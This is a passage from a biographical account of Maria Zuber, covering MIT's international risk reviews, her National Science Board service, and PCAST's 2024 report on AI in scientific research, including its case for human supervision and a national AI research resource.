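In the best-documented case, the new process led MIT to decide in 2019 not to accept new projects or renew existing ones with the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. MIT cited federal investigations into sanctions violations. According to The Tech's *MIT instates new review process for ‘elevated-risk’ international proposals* (2019), MIT had fewer than five agreements with Huawei and none with ZTE, and it let the Huawei agreements continue until they expired. Zuber said that MIT would reconsider if Huawei resolved matters with the US authorities.

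This was a relatively easy case, because federal investigators had already identified the problem. It is weak evidence of how the group would weigh valuable research against a less certain risk to human rights. Zuber said the effect on research so far was minuscule, though hard to measure. She said the process protected researchers and was better than federal intervention, because MIT knew its own people and projects. She added that no one in government had threatened to cut MIT's funding.

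Contract reviews do not cover everything professors do abroad. Zuber and Lester introduced guidance on outside academic appointments, consulting and start-up companies in a letter to faculty, *Mitigating risk in international and outside professional activities*.

### The National Science Board

Zuber began working for the federal government well before her vice presidency at MIT. In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed her to a commission on how to carry out his space exploration policy, which aimed to return astronauts to the Moon and eventually send them to Mars.

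President Obama appointed Zuber to the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, in 2013. The board approves the foundation's major funding awards and guides its future direction, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026). It typically has 25 members, whom the president appoints to staggered six-year terms so that the whole membership does not normally change at once. Senate confirmation for members ended in 2012, according to Widder's *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), so Zuber's appointment did not require a Senate vote.

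The board elected her chair in 2016, and she served until 2018, the year President Trump reappointed her as a member. Her coal article, published during this period, identified her as chair, but in it she argued from her own history and did not claim to speak for the board. In January 2018, when the board published its regular survey of American science and engineering, Zuber said the United States still led by many measures but warned that its lead was shrinking in important areas.

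On 24 April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 board members without explanation, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. Zuber had left the board by 2023.

### Presidential advisor at MIT

Zuber remains MIT's presidential advisor for science and technology policy. She reports to Kornbluth and represents MIT's views and priorities to governments and other outside organisations. She also oversees the MIT Washington Office and develops research partnerships with federal agencies, states and non-governmental organisations.

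In this post, according to MIT's *Presidential Advisor for Science and Technology Policy*, she gives strategic advice to Lincoln Laboratory, Haystack Observatory and campus laboratories that work on defence or national security. Responsibility for running them has passed to Waitz. Zuber still sits on the Senior Risk Group, but without a vote.

Zuber also joined the boards of Textron, which makes aircraft and defence equipment, in 2016 and Bank of America in 2017.

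## Co-chairing the President's science council and its advice on AI

On 16 January 2021, four days before his inauguration, Joe Biden introduced Zuber as a co-chair of PCAST, the President's science council. Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, was the other co-chair from outside government, and the two were the first women to hold those posts. Zuber stayed on as MIT's vice president for research.

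In her speech that day, Zuber said she wanted to help restore trust in science and would keep advocating for it "in a non-partisan manner", The Brown Daily Herald reported. She had some claim to being non-partisan, having already held advisory posts under two Republican presidents and one Democrat.

The President's science adviser was the third co-chair. Eric Lander, Biden's first science adviser, resigned in 2022 because of abusive behaviour, according to Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026). Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the adviser when the council worked on AI. Biden named the council's other members eight months after his inauguration. Zuber's term ended in January 2025 at the latest, when President Trump established a new council, according to the White House's *President Donald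 J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025).

### How a question becomes a report

PCAST advises the President but cannot make policy. A few of its members form a working group on a question, consult experts and write a draft. The full council reviews the draft and votes on it in a public meeting, where outsiders can comment. The approved report then goes to the President.

Ten of PCAST's 28 members formed the working group for *Supercharging Research* (2024), the council's report on AI in science. They consulted 18 experts, several of whom worked for the administration that the council was advising, including Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI. The experts did not review drafts, and the council took sole responsibility for the conclusions.

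Zuber and her co-chairs opened and closed the public meetings, moderated discussions and certified the minutes. The council's other subjects included nutrition, groundwater, greenhouse gas emissions, the social sciences and the resilience of computer-controlled infrastructure, as the titles in PCAST's *Press Releases* show.

### The AI sessions of 2023

The council met Biden at the White House on 4 April 2023 to discuss AI. In *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President’s Council of Advisors* (2023), Biden thanked Zuber by name and said technology companies should make sure their products are safe before releasing them. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he said it could be. The press saw only about four minutes of the meeting, and the council briefed Biden in private.

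*PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) also reported a speech Prabhakar had given a few days earlier. She said that wealthy companies were driving the most advanced AI research, and that the administration wanted to create a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers shared computing and data. Creating the NAIRR became the council's main practical recommendation a year later.

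In May the council launched a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or other material from a prompt. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Laura Greene, chief scientist of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, led the group. PCAST (2023) asked the public for advice on the technology's opportunities and risks. The group's first concern was how to counter AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes without restricting free speech, according to *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*.

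PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023) summarises two public sessions on AI that the council held in San Diego on 19 May. The first dealt with science. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia described a model that had learned from past weather and could produce forecasts about 45,000 times faster than existing models. That speed lets forecasters run many more versions of the same forecast and so better estimate the risk of extreme weather. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described AlphaFold, which had predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins.

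Zuber moderated the discussion after the second session, on AI's effects on society. Its three speakers were more worried:

- Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, said that ChatGPT had cited articles that did not exist and had invented a sexual harassment scandal about a law professor. He wanted research on how to evaluate generative models, which lack the built-in measures of success that simpler prediction models have.
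- Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, blamed much of the rise in American inequality since about 1980 on automation that removed workers' tasks without creating new ones. He feared that AI would do the same. He thought it could instead make workers more skilled, but that the industry was heading the other way and only a large regulatory shock was likely to change its course.
- Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, had found that most people could not tell AI-written text from human writing. Her team had also sent AI-generated letters on guns, health and schools to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators. She feared that people would stop trusting anything they read, and that fake letters could mislead politicians about public opinion.

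The minutes cover the speakers' talks but not the discussion that followed, so they give no indication of what Zuber asked or thought.

The council met Biden again in San Francisco on 27 September. In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), Biden thanked Zuber and warned of the "profound risk" of handling AI badly. The closed discussion was about AI's uses in science. According to the September minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), members discussed predicting extreme weather, designing new materials and understanding the origins of the universe.

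Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, made that focus official. It asked PCAST to report on AI's potential role in research on major societal and global challenges. Tao later explained that the order had asked other agencies and groups to examine AI's effects on national security, education and labour markets. Most of what had worried Acemoglu and Kreps was therefore outside the report's scope. The list of experts consulted still includes people from the BBC and Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, probably because the group had started with disinformation.

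The council approved the report unanimously in an hour-long online meeting on 23 April 2024. It published *Supercharging Research* six days later.

### What the council recommended

PCAST's three goals were to empower human scientists, use AI responsibly and share basic AI resources. It expected each to help the others. Shared computing would let more scientists use and test AI tools, good practice would make it safer to share data and models, and a larger group of capable users would find applications that justified the cost.

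It made five recommendations:

1. Expand shared computing, models and data, above all by enlarging NAIRR and funding it fully.
2. Give approved researchers secure access to federal datasets, with protections for privacy.
3. Support AI research that brings together universities, companies and government laboratories.
4. Consider requiring researchers who receive federal money to plan for responsible AI use from the start of a project, including how people will supervise any automated steps.
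5. Encourage scientists to experiment with AI assistance, and give more credit for work such as assembling a reliable dataset.

One of the council's main examples of what AI could do is the search for better superconductors, materials that carry electricity with little or no loss of energy. Hospitals depend on them for MRI scanners, but the practical ones are expensive, easily damaged and work only when extremely cold. Scientists have found nearly all of them by trial and error, because no one has been able to design one from theory.

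The council proposed using AI to narrow the search. A model would first learn from data on what known materials contain, how they are made and how they behave. It would then predict the properties of untested compounds, such as the temperature below which each would superconduct. Researchers could discard the compounds that looked unpromising or too hard to manufacture, and make and test the rest.

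Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100,000 candidate compounds are useful superconductors. A model that identifies 8 of the 10 and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the others would leave about 1,008 compounds to test instead of all 100,000. The chance of success in each experiment would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 126. Even so, about 1,000 of the experiments would fail, and the model would have rejected two of the useful materials.

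It is uncertain whether a real model could do this well, and Greene herself expressed the strongest doubt. At the April meeting, according to PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), she said nobody in her field believed that DeepMind's discoveries would help to identify new materials. Greene works on correlated electron materials, in which electrons affect one another so strongly that the usual simplified calculations fail. These materials include many unusual superconductors.

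Her objection exposes a gap in the council's evidence. PCAST pointed out that company researchers had used AI to design millions of new materials, nearly half a million of which were probably stable enough to grow in a laboratory, but a stable material is not necessarily a superconductor. The executive summary also lists superconductors among the materials that scientists were "already employing AI to create", whereas the chapter it summarises says only that AI could be valuable in the search.

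Greene instead suggested interviewing researchers whose hunches about new materials had proved right, then using AI to search the scientific literature for similar candidates. Tao added that laboratory experiments would be the final test.

### Zuber's part in the AI report

Zuber was not one of the ten members of the working group. The report's opening letter to Biden carries the council's name and no individual signatures. She attended the meeting and the vote was unanimous, so it is fair to say that she supported the report, but not that she wrote any particular passage.

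The letter's praise for the administration's "forward-looking approach" and "bold work" on AI also shows a limit to non-partisanship in a body that the President appoints. But a president of either party could have adopted most of the letter's recommendations.

Zuber's one recorded contribution to the April discussion was to ask whether the working group had considered what makes a dataset high-quality and trusted, with requirements for archiving and peer review. Tao replied that there were standards for making data open and replicable and for tracking where they came from, and that NAIRR could set the standard for open datasets. He and Greene cited the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Greene added that AI might examine original datasets for signs of error.

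Neither Tao nor Greene explained who would review the data or what a reviewer would check, though a dataset that is easy to find and reuse can still be wrong. Zuber knew this problem from her Clementine map of the Moon, which had depended on filtering out false laser readings. An AI model trained on such data without filtering could learn the false readings as well as the terrain.

At the end of the meeting, Zuber and Prabhakar thanked the working group for a useful and impactful report. The May 2023 and April 2024 minutes record no opinion from Zuber on how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it.

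### The case for human supervision

PCAST wanted AI to assist scientists, not replace them. McKenzie (2024), in *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*, also emphasized this point. The council took this position partly because generative models could state falsehoods convincingly and were far too unreliable to run continuously without human oversight. Errors could also spread, because scientists build on one another's data and findings.

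The council also argued that AI can search enormous datasets without tiring, while people can plan strategically and draw conclusions from much less data. It concluded that scientists should continue to direct research even after AI improved, and that automated laboratories would need expert supervision for decades.

Council members disagreed about how much an AI system could check its own work. William Press, a computer scientist and biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, had asked a language model to write code for analysing census data, then asked it how to check the results for bias. The model wrote another program to do so. Press thought such tools could check their own work without the pride of ownership a person might have.

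The physicist Saul Perlmutter worried that AI could help people produce work that looked like real analysis but answered the wrong question. Press's method would not necessarily catch that mistake, because a program that checks for bias does not test whether the user asked a sensible question. Tao preferred to pair AI with independent checks, such as formal verification, in which software tests every step of a mathematical argument.

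Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that in October 2026 an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core algorithm for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. That result does not fit PCAST's picture of AI as an assistant, at least in theoretical computer science, where software can check a proof without waiting for laboratory results.

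### The case for NAIRR

The council's first argument for public computing was that it would help scientists replicate research. If a scientist uses a model that only a few people can access, others cannot properly check the result. PCAST also feared an "AI monoculture", in which most research depends on a handful of companies and their models, causing scientists to overlook better methods.

NAIRR was meant to widen access, but in April 2024 it was a small two-year pilot that had started in January and ran on donated resources. Congress had appropriated no dedicated money for it. An earlier federal task force had estimated that the full version would need about $500 million a year for six years. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist and a member of the working group, warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI through underinvestment, and noted that India had announced $1.2 billion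 for national AI infrastructure.

Even the full NAIRR would have been too small to put universities on equal terms with the largest companies, because American industry was, by PCAST's account, investing tens of billions of dollars in AI research. The council also had a more realistic use in mind for it, developing smaller models that are cheap to run but powerful enough for many scientific purposes.

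Andrea Goldsmith, Princeton's dean of engineering, pointed out that applying for computing time is difficult, so a shared resource might still favour experienced applicants. Tao replied that NAIRR could eventually offer scientific models that were already trained, which would need much less computing. Researchers at small institutions would still have to know the resource existed and how to use it.

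Arnold asked how open resources could also be secure. Dally said developers could sign a model cryptographically so users would know no one had altered it, and Tao mentioned ways to protect private data. Neither method stops someone from misusing a genuine model. PCAST accepted that some models and data would need restrictions, and called for closer oversight of research that could make pathogens more dangerous.

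Four of the ten working-group members were from Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Google Cloud, which sell chips or computing services of the kind a larger NAIRR would need. This is a reason to examine the recommendation carefully, though the council's warning against dependence on a few providers hardly served those companies' interests. Academic researchers also supported a public role. The Computing Community Consortium, in its response to the 2023 call for public input, stressed that academic research could help address the risks of generative AI.

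Someone who shared that call online complained that it did not seem to be specifically about existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. The same is true of the final report. Its summary warns of errors, bias, loss of privacy, energy use and malicious users, but not of AI systems escaping human control. The council could fairly reply that Biden had asked about scientific research, but that scope also makes the report a poor guide to what the council's members, including Zuber, thought about AI's most extreme risks.

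### The council that followed

Trump established his own PCAST in January 2025 but did not name its first 13 members until 25 March 2026. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, reported that almost all were current or former chief executives of major technology companies. The co-chairs would be David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Garisto (2026) in *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. Kratsios said the council would focus on what emerging technologies mean for American workers and on keeping the United States in the lead.

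The new council's work thus included effects on workers from the start, whereas Biden's order had assigned that subject to others. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, provides some continuity. She belonged to the working group that wrote *Supercharging Research*, and the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists her among Trump's appointees, along with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google co-founder Sergey Brin.
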